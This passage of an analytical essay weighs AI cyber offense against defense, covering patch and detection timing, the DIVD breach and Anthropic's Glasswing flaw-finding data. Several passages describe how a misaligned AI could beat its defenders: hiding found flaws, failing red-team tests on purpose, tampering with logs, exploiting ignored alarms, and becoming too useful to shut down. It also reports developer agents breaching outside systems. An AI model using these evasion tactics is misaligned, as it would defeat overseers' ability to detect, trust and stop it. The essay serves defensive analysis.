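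Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, but about seventy attempts with it cost as much as one with Opus, so its low price partly makes up for its lower ability when an attacker can keep trying.

### Giving defenders the strongest models first

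Developers can add to the head start through restricted release, which gives vetted defenders, such as companies that run power grids or maintain widely used software, access to the strongest cyber models before the public. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives* reports that Anthropic limited the initial release of Mythos Preview to critical industry partners because of its unusual cyber risk.

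One company cannot preserve a long head start alone, because the added time ends when a competitor offers a similar model more widely. Developments Today relays a report that AISI's tests showed comparable abilities emerging in other leading models, and AISI itself dates the jumps in ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 to the same month. If the competing model is closed, its developer can still watch for misuse, so wide availability does not immediately let every criminal use the model unchecked.

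Restricted release also protects some defenders much better than others. A large cloud provider has staff who can use a new model on the day it arrives. A small clinic is unlikely to get access and benefits mostly when its suppliers repair the software it uses. Admitting more organizations would spread the protection, but access could leak from each new partner.

### When the newest model is the attacker

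These lags and delays protect against outsiders who have to wait for a weaker or later model. A misaligned AI may itself be the newest model. In that case it has its abilities as soon as training produces them, while defenders elsewhere have to wait for its release. If a developer works with the model for two months before any partner receives it, those partners start two months behind it, however far open-weight models lag. Barten and Martin's early strike begins at this point, inside the laboratory.

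Toner says that her argument does not cover AI takeover. Societies have long experience adapting to powerful tools in the wrong hands, but none dealing with machines smarter than people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work in that case.

Restricted release could even help such an attacker. The vetted partners run the systems that would be its most valuable targets, and they would be showing it their code. It could report most of the flaws it found, gain their trust and keep a few for itself. Partners can check a reported flaw by reproducing it, but that does not reveal flaws the model left out. They could also give the code to models from other developers, which might find some of the missing flaws if they do not share the first model's aims.

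The same difficulty arises with Buterin's reply to AI 2027, a scenario in which misaligned AI systems take control of the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, opened the reply to discussion in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin objected that the scenario lets the leading AI become enormously powerful while everyone else's defenses barely improve. But if the leading AIs are misaligned and work together, people would be relying on them to design the defenses. The AIs could fail to develop defenses that would stop them, or supply versions that did not work.

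Buterin's case is stronger in a world with many independent developers whose AIs do not collude. In 2023 he doubted that a balance among such AIs would last, because the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead, after which nothing could restore it.

### What remains of the head start

Defenders can use older models to help guard against the newest one. A developer has tested these for longer and may be able to run many copies to review the new model's code and actions. Running many copies helps when the work can be divided, as in reading millions of log entries, but not with flaws the older model cannot recognize at all. If the new model can find 1,000 flaws and the old one can find at most 900 of them, the old one will miss at least 100, however many copies search. Longer testing is also only partial evidence that an older model can be trusted, since it could be concealing its aims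 too.

Defenses already in place, such as last year's software patches, do not depend on who gets the next model first. This is the best reason to follow Buterin's order and build protection before anyone knows which model will be hostile.

Defenders also know their own systems. They have the source code, the network plans and records of normal activity, and they know which machines they can disconnect without stopping essential work. An attacker has to learn these things, and its exploration may leave traces. The advantage is weakest inside the laboratory, where the AI may have helped write the software and may know how its developers monitor it. Developers could preserve some of this advantage by keeping part of the monitoring where the model can't access it.

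### Do defenders need every capability the attacker has?

If defenders need to match the attacker's abilities, being one model behind may be fatal. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* proposes that an aligned AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the systems it defends against if it is to defend indefinitely against existential threats from misaligned AI without itself harming humanity's potential. Its level of each capability might be higher or lower than the attacker's, and it might also need capabilities the attacker lacks. The post offers the thesis tentatively but concludes from it that weak AI cannot defend against strong AI.

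The argument for the thesis starts from the claim that attackers and defenders need some of the same knowledge and skills. A hacker and a security engineer both have to understand operating systems and networks, and both have to look for vulnerabilities, especially when a single failure would be too damaging to learn from afterwards. This overlap exists even when the two sides fight in different ways. Soldiers in an occupying army and a guerrilla force both need to shoot well when they meet. Defenders often need extra skills too, such as tracking suspects.

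The post also gives the main reason to doubt the thesis, which is that defenders may not have to find every vulnerability if one countermeasure works against a whole class of attacks.

The air filters that Bostrom recommends are one such countermeasure. The engineers who design them need to understand airflow and particle size, but not how to make a pathogen. However, filters don't prevent infection by touch, and they protect people only in buildings that have them.

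Offline backups also help defenders who don't know how an attack works. A hospital can restore its records after an intruder deletes them, even if nobody learns how the intruder got in. An AI cannot reach a disconnected disk over the network. But backups cannot undo the theft of secrets, and if the intruder was present for months, recent copies may contain its code.

The post uses mathematical proofs as its example. In formal verification, engineers prove that a program has a property, such as never writing outside its assigned memory. The proof rules out every attack that depends on breaking that property, including attacks nobody has thought of. Writing the proof may take great skill, but a much simpler program can check it. Defenders could therefore accept a proof from an AI they do not trust, as long as they trust the checker and have stated the right property. The proof would not protect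 against hardware faults or an employee who gives away a password.

These cases show that the thesis does not hold for every defense. Barten and Martin's classification allows for this, since it separates measures that need no AI, measures that need weaker AI, and measures that need an aligned AI capable of takeover itself. The thesis is more plausible for the contest as a whole, because an attacker can avoid the filter, the backup and the proven program and choose a route that has no such protection. Defenders then have to recognize and respond to an unfamiliar attack, and weaker models may not be able to do that.

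Testing is another reason for defenders to want attacker-level ability. A weak defender can install a strong barrier but may not know whether a more capable opponent could get around it. Defenders can get a better idea by having the best available models attack it under controlled conditions. If one of those models is secretly hostile, a successful attack still reveals a weakness, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the barrier works, because the model may have failed on purpose.

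## Time to detection against time to irreversible harm

When a barrier fails, defenders have to notice the attack and stop it before the damage becomes permanent. The detection time, T_det, runs from the start of the attack until defenders know of it. The response time, T_resp, runs from then until they have contained it. The time to irreversible harm, T_harm, runs from the start of the attack until nobody can undo the damage. Defense by reaction works only if:

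T_det + T_resp < T_harm

Defenders have to detect and stop each attack before the harm becomes irreversible, and a good average response time can hide failures. Suppose that harm becomes permanent after five hours. Detection and response together take one hour on nine days out of ten, but ten hours on the tenth, when most of the staff are on holiday. The average is only 1.9 hours, yet one attack in ten succeeds if attacks come at random, and an attacker that knows the holiday calendar can succeed every time by choosing those days.

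Air filters, proven programs and other defenses that are already working when the attack starts don't have to meet this condition.

### Which harms are irreversible

People can restore many services after an attack. In August 2025 an intruder disabled Nevada state government systems with ransomware, which encrypts files so the attacker can demand money to unlock them. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Hackers entered system 3 months before Nevada cyberattack, report says*, the disruption lasted 28 days, and the state recovered about 90 percent of the affected data without paying.

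A company can change a stolen password, but it can't take back stolen model weights, because the thief can make more copies and the company can't find out how many exist. If a misaligned AI copies its weights to outside computers, its developer can no longer end the attack by switching off the developer's own machines.

Deaths are irreversible, and a spreading pathogen may become impossible to contain before most of its victims are infected, since health workers can isolate ten patients but may be unable to find ten thousand. Early detection is therefore critical in biology. For institutions, the point at which harm becomes irreversible is harder to locate. People can reverse a stolen election while courts, police and the press still work for the public, but not once the attacker controls those who would have to reverse it, which may not happen on any single day.

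Irreversible harm can also be minor. Lahousse (2026), in *Incident bij Albert Heijn en aanval op Franse koelingen*, reports that one night in October 2026, attackers remotely switched refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets to defrost. The shops could not recover the fresh food they had to throw away, but it was replaceable.

Defenders therefore face several deadlines in a single attack. Data theft may be complete within minutes, but a catastrophe might take days or weeks, and a permanent loss of human control might take much longer. If defenders miss the first deadline, they can still meet the later ones.

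### Nineteen hours between alarm and response

On the evening of September 21, 2026, an attacker using an AI agent broke into the network of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a mostly volunteer group that looks for software flaws and warns the owners of affected systems. DIVD and the security company Merlon published a full reconstruction on November 25. According to WATTBA's *AI-agent kaapte binnen 1,3 seconde een beheerderssessie bij DIVD* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, DIVD acted 19 hours later, and closing off all access took another nine hours.

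Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, had given nearly the same figures at a conference two weeks earlier. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he put detection at 19 minutes, a negligible difference of four minutes in a total of more than 28 hours. DIVD CSIRT, the institute's incident response team, lists the case as open from September 22, which fits a response that began the following afternoon. An early report, Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, dates the first suspicious activity to September 24. DIVD published its first blog post about the attack that day, so the report may give the date of the announcement rather than the discovery.

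Whether detection took minutes or hours depends on when someone read the alarm. If nobody read it until the next afternoon, detection took 19 hours and the response nine. If someone read it right away but hesitated, detection took 15 minutes and the response 28 hours. The total is the same, but the first case requires someone on duty at night and the second requires someone with the authority to act. WATTBA identifies the decision to intervene as the weakness.

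The attacker took the titles of about 41,000 helpdesk tickets and almost 49,000 email addresses. DIVD says the attacker did not get data on undisclosed vulnerabilities, although they could read some old emails about vulnerabilities and lists of affected systems. DIVD later shut down and rebuilt everything in its data center, which restored the systems but could not undo the theft. Network segmentation, the division of a network into closed-off parts, limited the damage by keeping the attacker from going deeper during the hours when nobody responded.

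During the roughly 26 hours the attacker was inside, the agent wrote 990 scripts, about one every 95 seconds. DIVD estimates that a person would have written a few dozen at most. But the agent was careless. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) quotes DIVD calling the attack "loud and very very messy" and describing how the agent interfered with its own work. The quick alarm is therefore weak evidence about how soon defenders would notice a careful AI.

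### When a developer's own agents attack

AI developers should be better placed than most victims to detect a breach quickly, because they run the agents and can record what they do. Three incidents from 2026 suggest that this is not enough. Xataka's *La IA está rompiendo todas las barreras de la ciberseguridad* mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic admitted their agents had breached several outside systems, including some of the Australian government's.

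| Incident | Start | Later dates | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | July 11 | Hugging Face discloses the attack on July 16; OpenAI traces it to its own agents on July 20 | 5 days; 9 days |
| OpenAI incident at the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance | June 18 | OpenAI knows in August; the government learns of it on September 10 | 6 to 11 weeks; 12 weeks |
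| Anthropic's models breach three organizations during tests | April | Anthropic discloses the breaches on July 30 | 3 to 4 months |

A company may discover a breach well before disclosing it, so the disclosure dates give only upper limits on the detection time. The Hugging Face case has the clearest dates. The attack ended on July 13. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company identified its agents as the likely attackers on July 20 and then moved to contain them. Only OpenAI could stop all the agents, and it did not know they were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

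Hugging Face and OpenAI therefore had different response times. A victim can end the attack on itself by closing its own systems. The developer can stop the agents themselves, but it first has to trace the damage to them, and until it does, they can attack other targets.

METR independently investigated the agents' behavior and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 had joined the attack. Those agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. If so, they had little reason to hide for long afterwards. A misaligned AI with long-term plans would have more reason to hide, and it might also tamper with the records its developer relies on.

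### How fast an attack grows during the delay

The harm a delay causes depends on how quickly the attack grows. If the number of machines an intruder controls doubles every d hours until defenders contain the intrusion, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in T hours. The table applies this formula to the timing of the Dutch case, using Symantec's figure of 19 minutes for detection. The doubling times are illustrative, and the intruder at DIVD did not spread in this way.

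| Timing | Total time | Growth if reach doubles every 4 hours | Growth if reach doubles every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at DIVD | 28 h 19 min | 135-fold | More than 300 million-fold |
| As at DIVD, but with immediate detection | 28 h | 128-fold | More than 250 million-fold |
| Response starts one hour after detection | 10 h 19 min | 6-fold | About 1,300-fold |
| Response starts one hour after detection, and containment takes one hour | 2 h 19 min | 1.5-fold | 5-fold |

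Better detection would have achieved almost nothing here, because detection was already the shortest part. Starting the response after one hour prevents most of the growth if the intruder's reach doubles every four hours, but if it doubles every hour, defenders also have to finish containment faster. The intruder would run out of machines before reaching the largest numbers.

The calculation assumes that the intruder keeps spreading at full speed while defenders contain it, which overstates the growth. It also assumes that containment takes nine hours however far the intruder has spread. That is optimistic when defenders start late, because clearing 135 machines takes more work than clearing six.

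The same formula gives the time defenders have if society can tolerate growth up to some limit K:

T_harm = d × log₂ K

For K = 1,000, this time is 40 hours if reach doubles every four hours, 10 hours if it doubles every hour, and 100 minutes if it doubles every ten minutes. Raising the limit tenfold adds only 3.3 doubling times, so a society that can absorb ten times as much damage gains about 13 hours against the slowest of these attackers and 33 minutes against the fastest.

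In practice, an attack usually stops spreading sooner because the attacker reaches machines it cannot enter. Network segmentation stops the spread earlier still, even when no staff are available to respond.

### Attacks that finish before anyone can react

Some attacks are over before a person could reasonably respond. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* discusses an incident that Microsoft described in November 2026, in which an AI agent stole secret data from a cloud service five minutes after it started searching. A security team that looks at every alarm within five minutes could still be too late. Xataka mentions a September report about a group of agents that deleted more than a hundred cloud storage accounts in seven minutes. Such a loss is permanent if the owners have no copies elsewhere.

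IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* relays a more extreme account from David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency. He said that AI agents stole data from one of his customers and encrypted its entire file system in 14 minutes, and that the company noticed nothing for about four and a half hours. Kennedy did not name the company, and nobody has independently verified his account. If it is accurate, even a response within one minute of detection would have come more than four hours after the harm.

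These cases became known because they were striking, so they don't show how long a typical attack takes. Automated attacks can also fail. Eurasia Review cites an Amazon report of a campaign against universities in East Asia in which some long attempts achieved nothing.

Defenders have to prevent harm from attacks this fast without first recognizing the attacker. Eurasia Review argues that the system holding the data should refuse any request outside the task assigned to a user or agent, whether or not anyone suspects an attack. O'Brien expects attackers to exploit new flaws almost as soon as they become public, so he tells organizations to assume that an intruder will get in. He advises them to block every program they have not approved and give each AI agent only the access it needs.

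These measures lengthen T_harm. An intruder that steals one employee's access can, within seconds, read what that employee is allowed to read, but reaching anything else takes further steps, and each one gives the defenders time. The measures also hinder legitimate work, because someone has to decide in advance what access each task requires.

### Attacks that stay below every alarm

A slow attack can defeat the same defenders by never setting off an alarm. Detection time then has no upper limit, and the defenders' ability to respond quickly doesn't help because nothing triggers a response.

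The intruder in Nevada got into the state's systems on May 14, 2025, and the state discovered the attack 102 days later, on August 24. A security program had found and deleted the malicious software on June 26, but it missed a back door, a hidden way into the system, which stayed active for another 59 days. Defenders who remove only the part they can see may think the problem is solved, end their response too early and search less carefully afterwards.

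There is some evidence that this is common. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) reports that security software had already marked 51 percent of the infected machines found in live scans as dealt with. The figure covers only machines found to be infected, so it does not mean that half of all clean-ups fail.

Sometimes investigators cannot measure the delay between a break-in and its detection. *Rapport OM, logbestanden en nieuwe lekken in Citrix* (Lahousse, 2026) describes a committee's findings on a 2025 break-in at the Dutch public prosecution service. The service did not monitor the systems the attackers entered, and investigators could say only that the attackers had installed a back door "on June 19 or earlier". The day before the committee's report came out, three Dutch security agencies asked organizations to keep their logs for at least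 half a year, because victims often could not supply any. If an intruder goes undetected for longer than an organization keeps its logs, no record remains of how it got in.

Response time can also be open-ended. *Onduidelijkheid over hackers in systemen Justitie* (Visser, 2026) reports on a hack of the Dutch justice ministry's IT organization in the summer of 2025. More than a year later, according to an investigation by the journalism program Argos, no one could rule out that the attackers still had access.

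A small daily chance of discovery adds up over time. If defenders have an independent 1 percent chance of finding a hidden intruder each day, they find half of such intruders within 69 days, and fewer than 3 percent remain hidden after a year. At 0.1 percent a day, 69 percent do. An attacker that knows exactly what the defenders monitor could bring its daily risk closer to zero. Defenders can respond by searching for intruders without waiting for an alarm, and by changing what they monitor so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date.

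Defenders can also rebuild systems on a fixed schedule, as DIVD did after it was attacked, whether or not they suspect an intrusion. A complete rebuild every 30 days would limit a hidden intruder to 30 days on any machine. This works only if the intruder isn't in the copies used for the rebuild and can't come straight back with a stolen password.

### Automatic response and the cost of false alarms

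The longest delay in the Dutch case came between the alarm and the response, and defenders can shorten it by deciding in advance how to respond. Tim Burke, who heads an IT services company, told Infosecurity Magazine that organizations should know beforehand who has the authority to isolate systems and block accounts. Organizations can also authorize a program in advance to disconnect a machine or lock an account as soon as certain signs appear. Nobody then has to be available when the alarm comes, and people review the decision afterwards.

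Most alarms are false, however. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts to companies' security teams increased almost eightfold between February and June 2026. Of these, 94.1 percent were noise and 5.8 percent were real security risks. The share that were attacks is probably smaller, since an employee's carelessness can also create a security risk.

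At these rates, a program that acts on every alert makes about 16 unnecessary interventions for each useful one. If L is the harm that a useful intervention prevents and C the cost of an unnecessary one, automatic action pays when:

0.058 × L > 0.942 × C

L must therefore be more than about 16 times C. This condition is easy to meet if the program locks one account for ten minutes, but much harder if it shuts down a hospital's network, because the shutdown could itself endanger patients.

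The Dutch supermarket chain Albert Heijn shows how disruptive a large shutdown can be. After a security incident on October 11, 2026, its parent company, Ahold Delhaize, took several systems offline as a precaution. Lahousse reports days of supply problems and canceled online orders, and the website, app and customer service were still down on October 16. The shutdown may well have prevented something worse. But a program that caused this much disruption by mistake would probably soon lose its authority to shut systems down.

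The obvious compromise is to automate minor steps that defenders can easily undo, and to leave more disruptive ones to people. Freezing an account or pausing one machine only has to slow the attack enough for someone to investigate. Deleting files automatically would be worse, since a false alarm could itself cause irreversible harm.

AI developers can tolerate more false alarms than hospitals can. If a developer automatically pauses its agents every time one contacts an unexpected outside system, it loses some computing time and research, but no patient is at risk. Automatic responses are therefore most practical inside the laboratory, where an early attack would begin. They become less practical once businesses and public services depend on the AI, because pausing it interrupts their work too.

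A capable attacker can also exploit automatic responses. It could trigger a shutdown so that the defense causes the damage, or set off false alarms for weeks until staff make the system less sensitive. The defender AI that makes these decisions must be able to disconnect important systems, so an attacker that corrupted it could disconnect them too. Limiting how much the AI can disconnect at once reduces this danger but also restricts what it can do in a real emergency.

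### What an attacker gains by waiting

In Nevada, after three months in the system, the intruder accessed several critical servers between August 16 and 24, including the one that stored passwords. It then deleted backup volumes and released the ransomware on August 24, so recovery was already harder by the time the attack became visible. An attacker that waits inside a system can leave defenders only minutes between their first warning and irreversible harm.

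An AI that waits can also learn which alarms people ignore and choose to attack at night or on a holiday. In a slow takeover, it might become so useful that shutting it down would cause serious damage, which would make defenders hesitate even after they had detected it.

But each day of waiting carries some risk of discovery. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of success if it strikes now and a 20 percent chance if it first prepares for 100 days. If the daily risk that defenders find and stop it is 0.1 percent, waiting gives it an overall chance of about 18 percent, so it does better to wait. If the daily risk is 1 percent, that chance falls to about 7 percent, and it does better to strike at once. Defenders who search hard for hidden intruders may therefore provoke an earlier but less prepared attack.

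## Software: finding and fixing flaws before they are exploited

Attackers often get into systems through unfixed software flaws. To protect a machine, defenders have to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, tell the maintainers, write a fix and install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw, or read about it, and then reach one machine that still has it. AI speeds up the search for both sides, but so far it has helped much less with the steps that only defenders have to take.

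### Finding flaws

DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran a controlled test of AI in defense through its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that concluded in 2025. The organizers planted flaws in software, and teams built AI systems to find and repair them automatically. Across 54 million lines of code, the systems found 77 percent of the planted flaws and patched 61 percent.

Because the organizers had planted the flaws, they also knew that the systems had missed 23 percent. The systems left about a fifth of the flaws they found unpatched, whereas in the zero-day model a flaw is harmless once a defender has found it. Suppose these systems defend a program with 100 flaws, and an attacker independently finds 77 of them. The attacker could expect to have about 18 usable flaws if finding a flaw were enough to protect the program, but about 30 if the flaw also had to be patched.

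Nobody has such an answer key for software in everyday use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the first weeks of a program that began in April 2026 and gives selected organizations early access to the model Claude Mythos Preview. In the first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. These numbers show that the software contained many flaws, but they don't measure how many remain.

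Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports a later, much larger figure. Anthropic says that its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, including more than 33,000 of high or critical severity. The number comes from a survey of some of its partners, fewer than half of whom disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so the share repaired is unknown.

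In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models and objects that Anthropic asks for trust without releasing the details. Anthropic does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each open-source finding it has reported or plans to report. Once it releases the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint to confirm that the finding hasn't been changed, but the fingerprint can't show that an unpublished finding is real.

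Finding a flaw is also only the first step in most attacks. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on the later steps using cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which it also measured the lag of open-weight models. Anthropic cites the institute's report that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both of its ranges end to end. This is good evidence that one model can connect many steps without a person directing each one, but weaker evidence that it could do so against real targets, which may have active defenders.

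### From a finding to a fix

Detailed public figures on repairing flaws exist mainly for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic has been scanning such software for flaws, and its dashboard shows how far the findings had progressed toward repair by November 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
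| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12 percent of the reported flaws, compared with 14 percent (75 of 530) of the high- or critical-severity flaws in May. Five more months had not cleared the backlog, but the percentages don't prove that repair is slowing down, because they cover different kinds of flaws and many of the November reports were recent.

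VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. Of these, 15 were made since early September, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings in the same period. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) says VulnCheck's number is lower than Anthropic's 629 because VulnCheck counts ledger entries marked "fixed", while Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article with an advertisement for its products. Neither number includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly in their own software.

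Security firms reviewed only 17 percent of the candidates. They confirmed 94 percent of those, but their total includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

Checking a report takes time even when it turns out to be wrong. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 he has published, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones, and nine still await a decision. Severity ratings may also be inflated. Cornelißen mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that highly. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

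Repair goes much faster when the organization that finds a flaw also fixes it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using an older Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Careful checking before a report goes out may also help. Cornelißen's far smaller project reported 120 findings to 15 open-source projects, each with reproducible evidence, and by its own count 80 percent are now fixed. These results are all self-reported, but they suggest that the delay comes largely from checking and coordination, and that better organization could shorten it. In June Anthropic announced that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them.

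The backlog of unrepaired flaws is itself a danger if the AI that found them is misaligned. That AI would have a list of thousands of weaknesses, most of them still open, even if it had reported every one to its developer. An outside attacker could get the same list by breaking into an organization that collects reports, such as the Dutch institute attacked in September, although that intruder did not get the data on undisclosed flaws. A defender that finds flaws much faster than anyone can repair them should protect the list as carefully as the software, and perhaps search more slowly.

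### From a fix to an installed update

Security researchers call a flaw an "n-day" once the software's maker has released a fix. The flaw remains open on every machine that hasn't installed the update. Finding an n-day takes less work than finding a zero-day because attackers can concentrate on the code that the fix changed.

AI has already automated the work of turning software fixes into attacks. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes a system that Google found on an unprotected server in 2026. It ran around the clock, identified the flaws that new fixes for popular website software had repaired, and attacked sites that had not yet installed the fixes. No person approved the individual attacks, and Google's researchers said they had not previously seen attackers use AI this way without a human in the loop.

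Meanwhile, organizations have become slower to install patches. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches puts the median time to patch at 43 days, up from 32. Organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting.

Attackers can be much faster than that. After an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure and five more did so within a week, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). In a campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, the attackers had their first victim less than four hours after they started work.

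The table shows what share of organizations would still be exposed at different times after a fix comes out. It assumes that everyone installs the fix eventually and that the chance of installing it is the same every day. Verizon's 26 percent suggests that the first assumption is too optimistic.

| Median time to install | Exposed after 4 hours | Exposed after 4 days | Exposed after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
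| 43 days | More than 99% | 94% | 62% |
| 14 days | 99% | 82% | 23% |
| 1 day | 89% | 6% | Almost none |
| 1 hour | 6% | Almost none | Almost none |

Cutting patching time from six weeks to two takes great effort and still leaves an organization with an 82 percent chance of being exposed on the fourth day. To stay ahead of an attacker that needs four hours, the organization would have to install most fixes automatically.

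Even installing a patch immediately can be too late. Attempted attacks on a flaw called PHP2Shell reportedly occurred four days before the patch and 19 minutes after disclosure. Both times could be right if some attackers knew about the flaw early and others learned of it from the announcement. A very fast update might have stopped the later attackers, but stopping the earlier ones would have required some other protection.

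Automatic updates also carry risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Suppliers usually limit this danger by updating a few machines first and checking for problems, but this leaves the other machines vulnerable to attack for longer.

### How many flaws attackers actually use

Attackers exploit very few of the software flaws that are disclosed, even as disclosures rise. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. New entries in CVE, the public catalog of software flaws, rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

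Part of the increase comes from how the catalog works. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (2026) reports Google's warning that automatic numbering can inflate the count. Linux, for example, accounted for about 5,000 entries with no observed zero-day exploitation. Monthly disclosures of flaws that Google rates as high-risk are a better indicator. They rose from 131 to 350, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), although Google attributes the increase to more affected vendors and to several vendors publishing at once.

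The low percentage is reassuring for a company deciding what to repair first, but much less so for a defender worried about a single decisive success. Adding thousands of minor flaws to the catalog lowers the percentage without making anyone safer, and the number of exploited flaws has grown. Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

Zero-day attacks have increased more slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 in 2026, with a jump to 22 in August. Google thinks most of the growth in exploitation came from flaws that already had a fix. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that either AI is not yet good at finding important zero-days or, less likely, attackers are finding many and hiding them. Attackers may also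 have little need for zero-days while so many machines lack recent updates.

These statistics could easily miss a patient AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a zero-day only if someone exploits it before a public patch exists, and only if investigators learn about it. An AI could collect a hundred unknown flaws for a single coordinated attack without adding anything to the monthly figures. In May 2026 the group reported its first case of a zero-day attack tool that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once.

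### How well the zero-day model fits

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders win at high levels of effort because a program has a fixed number of flaws and defenders eventually find them all. The new data support the idea that more searching removes more flaws, but give less reason to expect that anyone will find them all.

A program has a finite number of flaws, but how many can be found depends on the searcher. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 as it had two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The two searches may also have differed in effort. Still, a team that saw the older model run out of findings could have mistaken the limit of that model's ability for a sign that Firefox had few flaws left.

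In the first results from curl, by contrast, Mythos Preview reported five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities, but after hours of checking only one minor flaw remained. Well-maintained programs may therefore be approaching the point where today's models find few important flaws. A stronger model could still find more, and if the attacker is that model, it would know about them before the defenders did.

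Nobody has published a comparison of the zero-days that attackers used with the flaws already in defenders' private queues, which would directly test whether the two groups find the same flaws. VulnCheck counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so independent searchers do sometimes find the same flaws, but the count gives little indication of how often.

More than a fifth of the entries in Anthropic's ledger (1,654 of 7,349) are duplicates, which *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as repeats of the company's own findings. VulnCheck takes them as a sign that other people found the flaws first while the reports sat in the queue, which doesn't match that definition. Anthropic's models therefore found many flaws more than once, which fits the view that similar tools find similar flaws. That would help defenders against an attacker running a closely related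 model. However, some repeats may just be two symptoms of one mistake that turned up in the same scan.

The weakest assumption is that the program stays the same. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that even a security fix can introduce a new flaw. Lohn expects AI to produce more software, and more complex software, for defenders to protect. Google has tracked 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related programs since January 2025, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026. About half of these were in the frameworks that coordinate AI agents. These counts show how quickly a new kind of software adds to the attack surface, but not whether AI-written code has more flaws per line than human-written code.

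A simple calculation shows what matters in the long run. If programmers add b flaws a month and defenders remove a fraction f of the existing ones, the number of flaws settles at:

N = b / f

If a program gains 50 new flaws a month and 10 percent of its existing flaws are removed each month, the total settles at 500. If AI doubles the amount of code being written, and with it the number of new flaws, but also doubles the removal rate, the total is still 500, though each flaw lasts about five months on average instead of ten. This helps against an attacker that needs months to find and use a flaw, but does little against one that needs a day.

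Defenders can also reduce b by searching code before they release it. Google's AI found a flaw in the widely used database program SQLite this way, and the developers fixed it before any user had the affected version. Attackers can't exploit a flaw removed at this stage, and it needs no public report or update. If these tools keep improving, checking code before release may help defenders more than searching for old flaws.

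### Organizations that patch late

A large software company can adopt such tools quickly, but most organizations can't. Murphy and Stone contrast "leading-edge organizations", which have well-staffed security teams, with "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. In a UK government survey, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

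Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect was often close to rational. There were far more weak organizations than skilled attackers, so most were never worth the trouble. An attack pays for a criminal only if:

p × V > c

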